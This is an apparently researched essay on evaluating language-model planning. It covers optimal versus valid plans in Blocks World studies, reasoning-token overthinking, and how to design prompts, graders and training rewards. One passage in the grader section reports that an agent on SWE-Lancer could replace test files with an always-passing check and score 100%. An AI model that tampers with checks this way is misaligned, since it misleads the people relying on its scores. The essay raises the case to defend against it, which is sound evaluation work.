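These scores show a large improvement in finding valid plans, but they don't show how many plans were optimal. Corrêa and colleagues plot the lengths of the plans, some of which have more than 200 actions, but a reader would also need the optimal cost of each problem to judge the plans' quality.

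There is some evidence that many of the Blocks World plans were longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues looked at Gemini's reasoning and found that the model often put all the blocks on the table before building the goal towers. When the table has room for every block, this method can take almost twice the minimum number of moves.

Corrêa and colleagues also write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. This is compatible with the DeepMind study, where Gemini found optimal plans that A* couldn't find in a minute, because the two groups are describing different abilities. Gemini can't guarantee that a plan is optimal, whereas A* does so whenever it finishes. Gemini's optimal plans in the DeepMind study also came from problems with an unusually simple structure.

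*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) reports success rates and average plan lengths for nine models. The average lengths can't be used to judge optimality, because the models solved different problems. A model that solves only the easiest problems can have a low average even if it wastes moves on every one. The classical baseline was a version of LAMA, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans, so its plans can't be assumed to be the shortest possible either.

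### What do the results from late 2026 add?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked models to minimise the number of actions in their plans. They report that 83% of successful plans had the optimal length in the version of the test where models write the whole plan at once. The average score of a successful plan, calculated as the optimal length divided by the plan's length, was 0.95. The remaining 17% must therefore have scored about 0.7 on average, which means they were roughly 40% longer than necessary.

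This study came out in October 2026, but the four models it tested include GPT-4o-mini and one of Google's small Flash-Lite models, so it doesn't show what the strongest current models can do. Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action.

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tests much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on puzzles about getting cars to their destinations. On 1,000 of these puzzles, GPT-6.1 Terra solved 31.9% at the first attempt and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 26.6%. Both reached about 50% after feedback. These figures are the shares of puzzles solved, so they can't be compared with the optimal shares from the other studies.

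Gemini 3 Pro has had several successors since the DeepMind study. The model's results help show which problems lead to longer plans, but they are probably a poor estimate of how often today's best models find optimal plans.

### When are valid plans also optimal?

The last column of this table gives the share of valid plans that were optimal.

| Test | Model | Valid | Optimal | Optimal share of valid plans |
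|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues, High Towers | Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Grand Challenge | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 48% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, Blocks World | o1-preview | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Kumar and Cohen, 8×8 grid | DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 77% | 87% |
| Kang, solvable problems | Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 69% | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues, Grippers | o1-preview | 90% | 70% | 78% |
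| Bohnet and colleagues, Harvest | Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 21% | 64% |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Interleaved Harvest | Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 10% | 28% |

A model with a low success rate can still produce optimal plans. Gemini solved only 27% of the High Towers problems, but all of its solutions were optimal. The last column can be misleading, though, because it leaves out the problems that a model failed. If a weak model solves only the easiest problems, most of its valid plans may be optimal because those problems offer few chances to waste a move.

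Kumar and Cohen's other results on the same grid may be an example. When they gave DeepSeek V3 complete solutions to similar problems, it solved only 6% or 9% of the test problems, depending on how many solutions the prompt included, but all of those plans were optimal. With their own method it solved far more, but about one in seven of the valid plans was longer than necessary. The first approach probably didn't make the model better at optimal planning, since their method gave it extra help with optimality by correcting some legal moves that weren't on a shortest path.

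Whether moving blocks to the table first produces an optimal plan also depends on the goal. In High Towers and Grand Challenge, the goal doesn't specify where the blocks on top of a target should end up, so they can stay on the table. A model that clears the targets and stacks them will therefore produce an optimal plan without comparing alternatives. When the goal specifies positions for most of the blocks, putting them on the table first can waste up to one move per block.

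Optimal plans also seem harder to find when the parts of a problem affect each other. Kang measured how often one service's output was another service's input. With the more detailed prompt, this measure helped explain which problems each model solved optimally. The length of the optimal plan was, for most models, the strongest predictor of whether the model produced a valid plan.

The two Harvest sets give the clearest evidence for this, because the model and tower height are the same in both. Interleaved problems have twice as many targets for the same number of towers, so a fair comparison needs problems with similar numbers of targets. In standard Harvest, Gemini's plans for 14, 19 and 24 targets were all optimal. In the interleaved version, its plans for 16, 20 and 24 targets were all valid but 20% to 31% longer than necessary.

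## Do models spend reasoning on making sure a plan is minimal?

Models sometimes try to shorten a working plan even when the prompt doesn't ask for the shortest one. To make sure a plan is minimal, a model would have to show that no shorter plan exists, and there is little evidence that models do this. We can't determine whether they do by counting reasoning tokens, because models also keep reasoning after reaching a correct answer on problems where there is nothing to minimise.

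### What it takes to rule out a shorter plan

To check that the seven-move plan for the four-block puzzle works, a model has to follow every move. If it writes out the arrangement after each one, at perhaps 15 tokens each, the check takes about 100 tokens.

To be sure that seven is the minimum, the model also has to rule out every plan with six moves. The earlier proof does this by counting how many times each block has to move.

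A model that doesn't think of this short counting argument has to search. There are four possible first moves and at most six at each later step, so it could have to try up to 4 × 6⁵ = 31,104 sequences. If it kept track of repeated arrangements, it would have to write out at most 360 arrangements, but that would still take about 5,400 tokens, 50 times as many as checking the plan. With ten blocks, the same search could take billions of tokens, while the counting argument would be only slightly longer than for four.

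How much reasoning a model needs to make sure a plan is minimal therefore depends on whether it finds a good argument. The length of the reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it contains a complete proof.

### Do models try to shorten their plans?

The clearest evidence comes from Mantenoglou and colleagues, who explicitly asked DeepSeek-R1 for an optimal plan and labelled what it was doing at each point in its reasoning. R1 typically put together a valid plan first and then tried to shorten it, for example by noticing that the agent could carry an object along instead of coming back for it later. It also compared several possible continuations before choosing an action, but it didn't keep different routes open at the same time, as a search for an optimal plan normally would.

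Mantenoglou and colleagues point out that shortening a valid plan isn't guaranteed to produce an optimal one. In the four-block puzzle, for example, the eight-move plan stops working if any one move is removed, and the only seven-move plan starts with a different move. A model that keeps the first move and tries to improve the rest will never find the seven-move plan, and may wrongly conclude that eight is the minimum.

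This evidence is about one model from early 2025. The researchers give one annotated example and couldn't see the reasoning of the models that scored better.

Gemini 3 Pro also considered the length of its plan, although the prompt in the study by Bohnet and colleagues didn't ask for the shortest. In the problem where block b3 has to go on b16, the published summary of Gemini's reasoning lists the blocks on top of each target, sets out a plan, and then reads, "Let's double check to make sure the plan is optimized." It then states that no other interactions are possible and that the plan should work, and goes back over the block names.

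The summary contains no argument that a shorter plan is impossible, although counting the blocks that have to move, as in the previous section, is an easy way to show that Gemini's 22 actions are the minimum. Google's interface returns only a summary of the reasoning, so Gemini may have made this argument in the hidden part, or it may have written "optimized" without checking.

### What did Claude do after finding a solution?

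Shojaee and colleagues examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on all four of Apple's puzzles. They prompted the model to write out the complete list of moves for each solution it explored. A program extracted these lists, ran them through the simulator and recorded how far into the reasoning each one appeared.

On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then explored incorrect ones. The researchers call this overthinking and describe it as a waste of computation. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude explored incorrect solutions first and found correct ones later. On the largest puzzles, it found no correct solution.

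"Overthinking" is a questionable description of the Blocks World results, because the June prompt required a plan with the fewest moves. A model that has found an eight-move plan for the four-block puzzle hasn't finished the task, and one that has found the seven-move plan still has a reason to check whether six moves would be enough.

The trace analysis can't distinguish checking for a shorter plan from exploring aimlessly after finding a solution. It counts any valid plan as correct, including the eight-move one. Suppose Claude finds that plan and then tries to solve the puzzle in six moves. Every attempt must fail, and the simulator marks each one as incorrect, so the chart shows a correct solution followed by incorrect ones, just as it would if Claude were exploring aimlessly.

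The researchers' counting method also exaggerates the pattern. When Claude wrote the same list of moves more than once, they kept only the first copy. The Towers of Hanoi has just one shortest solution, so once Claude has written it, any new list is either wrong or longer than necessary. If Claude wrote the shortest solution, then a wrong list, then the shortest solution four more times, the data would contain one early success and one late failure. This could explain some of the fall in accuracy that Shojaee and colleagues report during Claude's reasoning on puzzles with one to four disks.

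The request for a minimum can't be the only reason Claude keeps exploring. Claude also kept exploring on the Towers of Hanoi, where the printed prompt asks only for a sequence of moves. In one published trace, though, Claude refers to an instruction to find the minimum, so it may have received a different prompt. Other kinds of problem provide better evidence that the wording isn't the whole cause.

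### Do models keep going when there is nothing to minimise?

They do, and often for a long time. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Much of this text repeated or rechecked earlier work. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step containing the correct answer. That step was typically in the first third to half of the reasoning, although its position varied a lot between questions.

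These figures don't mean that half of the reasoning is useless, because a model doesn't know its answer is right when it first writes it down, and checking is one way to find out. Extra steps can also help a model learn. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes small models trained to find shortest paths through networks. The training examples included worked reasoning that listed the length of the shortest path to each point, which also showed that the final path was the shortest. One of the two sets of examples was about 75% longer because it did the same kind of calculation less efficiently. Only the model trained on the longer examples handled new networks reliably.

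*ThinkBrake* (2025) forced models to stop and answer at every sentence boundary, then chose the best stopping point with hindsight. This cut reasoning tokens by 54% on mathematics and raised accuracy by about eight points across mathematics and tool use. But hindsight makes stopping early look better than it would be in practice, because a lucky answer at any of the many sentence boundaries can count as a success. If each of 100 stops had an independent 1% chance of producing a lucky answer, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. Real stops aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

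Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found much smaller gains from stopping early. At 379 points where a small DeepSeek model already had a correct answer, they compared stopping it with letting it continue. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. Even an ideal stopping rule would have raised overall scores by at most 1.8 and 2.5 points for the two models they tested it on.

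Zhou and colleagues also explain why longer reasoning can look harmful when it isn't. Models finish easy problems early, so the problems they are still working on after thousands of tokens are mostly hard, which lowers accuracy at those lengths. In the six models studied, continued reasoning generally preserved or improved their answers.

For planning, there is a further complication, because the amount of overthinking depends on what counts as correct. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives a useful measure. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each step and have the model answer several times from there. They then find the earliest point with the highest accuracy and calculate

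overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens up to that point) / (all reasoning tokens)

Suppose a model uses 3,000 tokens on the four-block puzzle. If stopped between tokens 900 and 1,600, it would give the eight-move plan, and if stopped any later, it would give the seven-move plan. With a validity-only checker, the overthinking ratio is 1 − 900/3,000, or 70%. With an optimality test, it is 1 − 1,600/3,000, or 47%. A rule that stops the model at its first valid plan would save 2,100 tokens and return the eight-move plan, which is fine if any plan will do but wrong if the user wanted the shortest.

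### What do 47 tokens per step tell us?

Bohnet and colleagues also recorded how many reasoning tokens Gemini used on each problem. On the problems it solved, it used about 47 tokens per action in the optimal plan, in all four problem sets. At that rate, a problem with a 22-action solution would take about 1,000 tokens, and one with 766 actions about 36,000. The researchers conclude that Gemini works step by step, tracing which blocks are on top of each target and keeping track of what has moved.

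That explanation is plausible and doesn't require the model to search for a proof that the plan is minimal. Longer plans take more tokens to work out and write down, whether or not the model tries to shorten them. Writing one action takes perhaps ten tokens, so 47 tokens per action would be enough to go over the plan four times.

The straight line is also evidence against exhaustive search. The number of possible arrangements grows far faster than plan length, so a model that wrote out every shorter alternative would need a rapidly growing number of tokens per step.

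But Gemini could have used about 47 tokens per step whether it proved that every plan was minimal or never thought about it. In most of these problems, a list of the blocks above each target gives both the plan and its minimum length, so the proof takes almost no extra work.

The interleaved problems would be more informative, because the shortest plan there depends on a shortcut that is easy to miss. Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini doesn't save tokens by settling for a longer plan, and either finds an optimal plan or fails. Their results contradict the second part, since 13 of its 18 valid interleaved plans were suboptimal. They don't list token counts for individual plans, so it's unclear whether the five optimal ones took more reasoning for their size.

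Failed answers tended to have high token counts. The researchers suggest that the step-by-step work had become too long for the model to complete. Failures at high token counts are also common when there is no minimum to find. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) includes 3SAT, a problem in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, and any solution that works is as good as another. On this problem, two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models usually used more tokens on incorrect answers than on correct ones. Hard problems may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

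Mantenoglou and colleagues found that reasoning tokens increased with the length of the optimal plan, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.87 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They suggest that models reason more deeply when the task demands it. But their prompt always asked for an optimal plan, so again we can't tell how much of the reasoning was a response to that request.

Models can also use many tokens when the prompt says that the shortest plan isn't needed. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid until they are in order. The prompt included the sentence "Any valid solution is acceptable; optimality is not required." In its best setting, GPT-5-Thinking solved 34 of 50 puzzles and used about 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle. Its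 solutions averaged 48.9 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 21.0.

That is almost 3,600 tokens for each move in the optimal solution, or 76 times Gemini's figure in Blocks World. A model can use many tokens and still produce a plan more than twice as long as necessary. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 was less efficient than Gemini, because the puzzles and models are different and many of the solutions took more than one attempt.

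Even this prompt somewhat favored short plans. After a failed attempt in that setting, Schepanowski and Ling told the model how many moves the optimal solution had and asked it to "try to find an efficient path", though they still allowed a longer one.

### Can models tell when something is impossible?

To show that a seven-move plan is minimal, a model has to show that no six-move plan exists. Tests of other impossible tasks give some idea of how hard this is. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes, some of which had no route to the exit. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 claimed that a route existed in 25 of 28 unsolvable mazes. Reporting a plausible path is easier than checking every corridor, so a model that answers immediately will tend to miss that no path exists.

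A correct answer of "impossible" doesn't prove that the model checked everything, either. One model in the study recognised all three unreachable mazes it was given, but it also declared another maze unreachable when there was a 41-step route.

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested more directly whether models use more tokens when a proof is harder. The problems were logical formulas that no choice of true and false values can satisfy. Such formulas are closely related to planning, because a researcher can write "this puzzle has a six-move solution" as a formula that is unsatisfiable if no such solution exists.

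Verma compared two kinds of formula that look similar, but the hard kind requires a much longer standard step-by-step proof than the easy kind. At the largest size, a conventional solver typically ran into 5,550 dead ends on the hard kind and 117 on the easy kind. A reasoning model that searched for a proof in the same way should use more tokens on the hard kind. The model instead used more on the easy kind when limited to about 16,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference when the limit was about 32,000.

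This is inconclusive evidence against treating token counts as a measure of proof search. The models weren't given the largest formulas, and the solver's results were closer together on the smaller ones they answered. They also only had to give a verdict, so they could guess. Both kinds of formula have a short proof based on odd and even numbers, which conventional solvers of this type usually miss. A model that noticed this proof would have no reason to spend longer on the hard kind.

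### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study seems to have given a reasoning model the same planning problems with both "find a plan" and "find a shortest plan" and compared its reasoning. PlanBench (Valmeekam and colleagues) came fairly close, but its prompt for an optimal plan also added action costs and used a different example. The strongest model it tested, GPT-4, didn't generate separate reasoning tokens.

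A good experiment would change only the instruction. Each model would receive every puzzle with three prompts:

- Find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal.
- Find a shortest sequence of moves that reaches the goal.
- Find a sequence of at most C* moves that reaches the goal, with the optimal cost filled in.

The last prompt separates finding a short plan from proving that it is the shortest. On the four-block puzzle, a model that knows it needs at most seven moves can stop once it finds a seven-move plan, but a model that has to find a shortest plan must still rule out six-move plans. If the second model keeps reasoning longer after finding the seven-move plan, the extra tokens may show how much reasoning it uses to check that the plan is minimal.

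The rest of the prompt should stay the same, and its example should show the answer format without solving a puzzle. An optimal worked example could encourage short plans even when the instruction doesn't.

The puzzles should include Apple's Blocks World, where a simple method often produces a longer plan than necessary, and DeepMind's Harvest problems, where clearing and stacking the targets is optimal. Checker Jumping would be a useful control because all its solutions have the same length. Asking for the shortest plan can't improve a valid one, so any extra reasoning goes into looking for a shorter plan that doesn't exist.

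The token limits also have to be the same for all three prompts. The researchers could repeat the experiment with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and count unfinished answers separately from invalid plans. If asking for the shortest plan lowers the success rate only at the smallest limit, the model is probably running out of tokens. To detect a ten-point difference between success rates near 50%, they would need about 400 answers per prompt, or somewhat fewer if they compare results on the same puzzles. Apple collected only 25 answers per puzzle size.

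For each answer, they should record whether the plan is valid, whether it is optimal, its optimality gap, and the number of reasoning tokens in total, after the first valid plan, and after the first optimal one. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a suitable way to find these points. A program goes through the reasoning sentence by sentence, and extracts and checks any answer it finds. The method doesn't assume that everything after the first correct answer is redundant. For planning, the program could run each list of moves through a simulator, and it should keep the repeated lists that Apple's analysis removed.

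This works only if the researchers can read the full reasoning, which in practice means using open-weight models. With models that return only a summary of their reasoning, they could still compare total tokens across the three prompts. A model may work out a plan without writing it as a complete list, so it would be worth stopping some answers partway and asking for a plan, as in the overthinking studies.

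The table shows how to interpret the main possible changes when the prompt asks for a shortest plan instead of any plan.

| Tokens after the first valid plan | Plans | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | More are optimal | The model looks for shorter plans and finds some |
| More | No more are optimal | It looks for shorter plans without success, or its first plans were already optimal |
| About the same | About as many are optimal | It does the same checking whatever the instruction |
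| About the same | More are optimal | It aims for a short plan from the start |
| More | Fewer are valid, and more answers are unfinished | The search for a shorter plan uses up tokens it needs to give an answer |

A model could search hard for a shorter plan without ever proving that none exists. Researchers could test for this by showing the model a valid plan and asking whether a shorter one is possible. Half of the plans would be optimal, and the rest would have one extra move. The model should have to produce the shorter plan if it answers yes, or explain why none exists if it answers no. Someone would have to check that explanation, because a model that always answered no would be right half of the time.

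## How should the prompt and the grader be matched?

The safest way to avoid a mismatch is to decide which ability to measure, write a prompt that asks for it, and only then write the grader. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the January 2026 draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, follows a similar order, from defining the objectives and choosing the tests to running them and then analysing and reporting the results. A researcher who starts with VAL because it already exists will measure validity, whatever the prompt asks for.

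### Decide what to measure

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions for a good test. *Task validity* means that a model can do the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an answer if and only if the model has done the task. The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular tests of AI agents, models that use tools and act over many steps. Seven tests had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

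Apple's June 2025 Blocks World test lacked outcome validity, because the eight-move plan passed although the prompt called for the minimum number of moves. Checker Jumping had outcome validity, since every complete solution has the same length. But it would lack task validity as a test of finding shortest plans, because a model can succeed without searching for the shortest one. A stricter grader would fix the Blocks World test but not this problem, which would require a different puzzle.

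The ability being tested therefore affects the choice of puzzles too. In *Position*, a paper calling for more rigour in research on planning with language models, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to match the difficulty of their problems to the kind of planning they are testing. In Apple's Blocks World, a test of validity mostly measures whether a model can follow a fixed procedure without mistakes. A test of optimality needs puzzles like these, where the obvious procedure wastes moves. Researchers should also generate new puzzles, as Corrêa and colleagues did, to reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers.

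### Write the prompt, then the grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, suggests testing a prompt's wording by checking whether two experts independently reach the same verdict on an answer. A researcher could show two colleagues the prompt and the eight-move plan. If the prompt is "Find a shortest plan", both should fail the plan. If it is "Find a good plan", they may disagree, and the prompt needs rewriting.

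This table gives a suitable grader for four common wordings. C is the cost of the model's plan and C* is the optimal cost.

| Prompt | Grader | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| "Find any valid plan" | Test validity | Share of problems with a valid plan |
| "Find a plan of at most k moves" | Test validity, then whether C ≤ k | Share solved within k moves, and how the researchers chose k |
| "Find a shortest plan" | Test validity, then whether C = C* | Share solved optimally, with the share of valid plans beside it |
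| "Find a plan that is as short as you can make it" | Test validity, then calculate C*/C | Average C*/C with failures counted as zero, and the share of valid plans |

The last wording doesn't suit a pass-or-fail grader, because readers may take it as either a demand for the shortest plan or a request to make an effort. A ratio gives some credit for a nearly optimal plan, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how much effort was enough.

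The prompt should also avoid "Find a minimal plan", because "minimal" can mean that no move can be removed from the plan, and the eight-move plan meets that definition. The prompt should state what counts as a move. A limit of eight moves in Apple's version of Blocks World corresponds to 16 actions in the four-action version, so a model that counts actions may reject a plan that is within the limit.

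### Why a stated limit is cheap to check

If the prompt asks for at most k moves, the grader only has to run the plan and compare its length with k, as in the planning competition's cost-bounded track. Deciding whether such a plan exists, a problem Katz and colleagues call *bounded plan existence*, can be extremely hard. But any working plan within the limit proves that one exists.

The researcher can choose how strict to make the limit. With 30 blocks in Apple's puzzle, a limit of 59 moves accepts only optimal plans, while a limit of 100 also accepts the 60-move recipe but rejects the 255-move one. Testing several limits would show roughly how efficient a model's plans can be.

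The researcher can make sure the limit is achievable by setting k to the length of a plan that a planner has already found. If k is below C*, the task is impossible, and an answer that correctly says so would fail unless the grader allows for it.

A researcher may want to include some impossible limits, such as six moves for the four-block puzzle. Models may do badly on these questions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks among their 50, and models recognised them in under 10% of episodes. A test with impossible limits should also include achievable ones, or a model could get full marks by always answering "impossible".

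### What if nobody knows the optimal cost?

A researcher can still bound C*. Any valid plan gives an upper bound, and a proof that every plan needs at least a certain number of moves gives a lower bound. Let U be the fewest moves in any known valid plan, and let L be the lower bound. A plan with C = L is optimal, and a plan with C > U is suboptimal. If L < C ≤ U, the bounds don't show whether the plan is optimal.

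Suppose the best known plan for the four-block puzzle had eight moves, and the only lower bound was the simple count of six. The optimality gap of the eight-move plan would then be between (8 − 8)/8 = 0 and (8 − 6)/6 = 33%. Once someone found the seven-move plan, the range would shrink to 14–33%, which would show that the eight-move plan is suboptimal. A proof that six moves are impossible would settle the gap at 14%.

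The same bounds apply to the quality ratio, so the true C*/C is at least L/C and at most U/C. In the example, the eight-move plan has a true ratio of 0.875, with a lower bound of 0.75 and an upper bound of 1.00. A researcher who publishes U/C should label it "relative to the best known cost" and publish the reference costs, so that others can update the scores when they find better plans.

Another option is to use only problems with known answers. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) do this in *ACPBench Hard*, a set of questions about the reasoning involved in planning, when they ask for a fact that can never become true. They leave out the question unless they know such a fact or know that none exists. This keeps wrong answers out of the answer key, but it also removes the problems that their software can't settle, which may be the hardest ones.

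### Tell the model about limits and scoring

Anthropic's guide advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. It mentions several tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which the instructions gave a score to reach but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions scored worse than models that ignored the stated target. The planning equivalent would be to ask for a plan of at most eight moves and then accept only plans with fewer than eight.

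Token limits belong in the prompt for the same reason. For example, a prompt could end with "You have 16,000 tokens for your reasoning and answer. An unfinished answer scores zero, and a valid plan scores the optimal number of moves divided by yours." A model with few tokens left and a nine-move plan for the four-block puzzle should submit that plan, because it scores 7/9 and an unfinished answer scores zero. If only a shortest plan counted, the model would lose nothing by using its last tokens to look for one.

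Researchers can leave the scoring rule out of the prompt, as ARC Prize does, if they want to know how efficiently a model works without being asked to be efficient, but they should say beside the score that they left it out.

### Test the grader with planted answers

Before grading any models, a researcher should run the grader on answers whose correct verdicts are known. This takes a few minutes for the four-block puzzle. The table shows the verdict each of three graders should return for seven such answers.

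| Planted answer | Moves | Any valid plan | At most 8 moves | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven-move plan | 7 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The eight-move plan | 8 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B to stack 2 and back, then the seven-move plan | 9 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The four-move plan that builds the tower on stack 2 | 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C to stack 0 (illegal), then the seven-move plan | 8 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
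| The seven-move plan, then A to stack 1 | 8 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| An empty plan | 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Each answer can expose a different bug. The eight-move plan catches a grader that uses "fewer than eight" instead of "at most eight". It also catches one that checks for wasted moves by removing them, since this plan fails if any move is removed. The four-move plan catches a grader that counts moves but doesn't check the goal. The answer with the illegal first move catches a grader that skips illegal moves, because the remaining seven moves solve the puzzle. The last eight-move answer reaches the goal and then leaves it, so it would pass if the grader stopped checking as soon as the tower was complete.

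Kokel and colleagues show how to automatically produce answers with wasted moves. For one of their tasks, they start with a plan and check whether one action, or two in a row, can be removed. If not, they add an action or a pair that leaves the plan valid. A researcher could use the same method to plant such an answer for every puzzle in a test.

The empty plan is worth including because some graders score it incorrectly. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that returned empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, more often than an agent based on GPT-4o. According to Zhu and colleagues, this happened because 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible and the grader only checked whether the database was unchanged. But if a puzzle starts in its goal state, the empty plan is optimal, and a grader that calculates C*/C has to handle 0/0.

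The checker should also be a separate program that the model can't alter. Katz and colleagues warn that when researchers build the checks into the code for one task, they may forget to test whether every action is on the permitted list. Zhu and colleagues found a worse problem in SWE-Lancer, a programming test. An agent could replace the test files with a check that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies the checklist to its own test, guards against this by having a separate agent calculate each score with a standard program instead of code written by the agent being tested.

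Planted answers test only the grader, so each puzzle also needs a reference solution. Anthropic recommends creating one for each task to prove that the task is solvable. That would have caught the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking". Anthropic also suggests that when a strong model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

### Count four kinds of answer

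A single percentage leaves out too much about planning performance, and the most useful counts are of optimal plans, suboptimal plans, invalid plans and unfinished answers. A report might read, "We asked for a shortest plan on 100 puzzles, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The model gave 60 optimal, 20 suboptimal and 12 invalid plans, and left 8 answers unfinished." Readers can then calculate that 80% of the answers were valid and that three quarters of the valid plans were optimal.

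Researchers who test models on other optimisation problems already do something similar. *GraphArena* (2024), a test of problems on networks, divides answers into missing, hallucinatory, suboptimal and optimal. A hallucinatory answer is one that breaks the problem's rules, for example by naming a group of nodes that aren't all connected. The study reports the share of optimal answers as accuracy, and the combined share of optimal and suboptimal answers as feasibility.

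Unfinished answers need their own category because they may need a different remedy. If the model hits its token limit after writing the first six moves of the seven-move plan, a higher limit might have been enough. If it submits the same six moves as its complete answer, the plan is invalid. The moves are identical in both cases, so the researcher has to record why the model stopped. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues assign every failure on a solvable task to one of five categories: unreadable output, an illegal action, a legal plan that misses the goal, running out of calls, or wrongly declaring the task impossible.

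Not all researchers agree on whether to report how far plans are from optimal. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025), which tests models on NP-hard problems, leaves this measure out because it makes sense only for valid answers, and the share of valid answers varied. The concern is reasonable, because a model that solves only the easiest puzzles can have a misleadingly small average gap from optimal. But researchers can avoid this problem by comparing two models' gaps only on the puzzles both solved, and reporting how many there were.

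Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting statistical uncertainty and simple baselines. In Apple's Blocks World, a good baseline would be the recipe that moves the whole left stack twice, which would score 100% for validity and 0% for optimality.

### Regrading old answers

If researchers keep their models' answers, anyone can grade them again with a different rule without rerunning the models. To regrade Apple's Blocks World answers, for example, someone would only have to compare the length of each valid plan with the minimum, 2N − 1.

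Zhu and colleagues did this for KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips. The original grader tried each program on random numbers but never changed the shape of the data or its layout in memory. They re-examined programs from an earlier study and found that the original grader had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

Regrading requires the full problems, the exact prompts and the complete answers. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) is a good example because all three are public. Researchers who study planning should also publish the token limit, the number of tokens used and the reason each answer ended.

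However, regrading can't change the prompt the models received. Apple's June prompt asked for a shortest plan, so if the models did receive that wording, testing their answers for optimality would remove the mismatch. If a study's prompt asked for any valid plan, regrading would only show how often the models happened to find a shortest one, and they might have done so more often if asked. Regrading also can't complete an answer that ran out of tokens while the model was looking for a shorter plan. In both cases, the researchers have to run the models again.

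A new grader can also get too much credit for a higher score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after fixes. One of the problems was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". But the researchers also fixed faulty tasks and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, so the grader's share of the rise can't be worked out from the two scores. Regrading the original answers would have measured it.

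### Using the checker as a training reward

Developers can also use a checker in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. The grading rule then affects what the model learns. Suppose a model can answer the four-block puzzle in two ways. It can follow a safe recipe, which gives the eight-move plan 95% of the time, or look for a shorter plan, which gives the seven-move plan 80% of the time. All other answers are failures.

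| Reward for a valid plan | Average reward for the safe recipe | Average reward for looking for a shorter plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C*/C | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| (C*/C)² | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1 if optimal, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With the first two rewards, training would favour the safe recipe, even though C*/C gives more credit for shorter plans. With the last two, it would favour looking for the seven-move plan. On harder puzzles, a model that almost never finds a shortest plan would get zero for nearly every answer under the optimality reward and have little to learn from. Developers could start by rewarding any valid plan and increase the penalty for extra moves later.

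Anthropic gives a similar warning about tests that developers use to improve a model: "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization." In its example, a developer who only tests whether a model searches the web when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. A checker that rewards only validity is one-sided in the same way, because it never penalises wasted moves.

### Is the extra work worth it?

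One objection to spelling out the grading rule in every test prompt is that the scores may not show how a model behaves with ordinary requests. People rarely state how efficient they want a plan to be. A haulage firm that asks for a delivery route doesn't add that it wants a short one, but it would still be annoyed by a pointless detour.

This justifies testing ordinary requests as well, but not hiding the rule in every test. The context can show that efficiency matters without using the word "shortest", for example by giving the price of each crane lift. If the context doesn't make this clear, the researcher can report the average ratio of optimal to actual cost instead of failing plans that the user might have accepted.

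Katz and colleagues discuss a related objection that real planning tasks are too vague for strict tests of correctness. They reply that researchers should define a precise version of the task. That makes grading possible, but a model may do well on the precise version and still misjudge what a vague request means. Researchers therefore shouldn't present the result as evidence of how well the model interprets vague requests.

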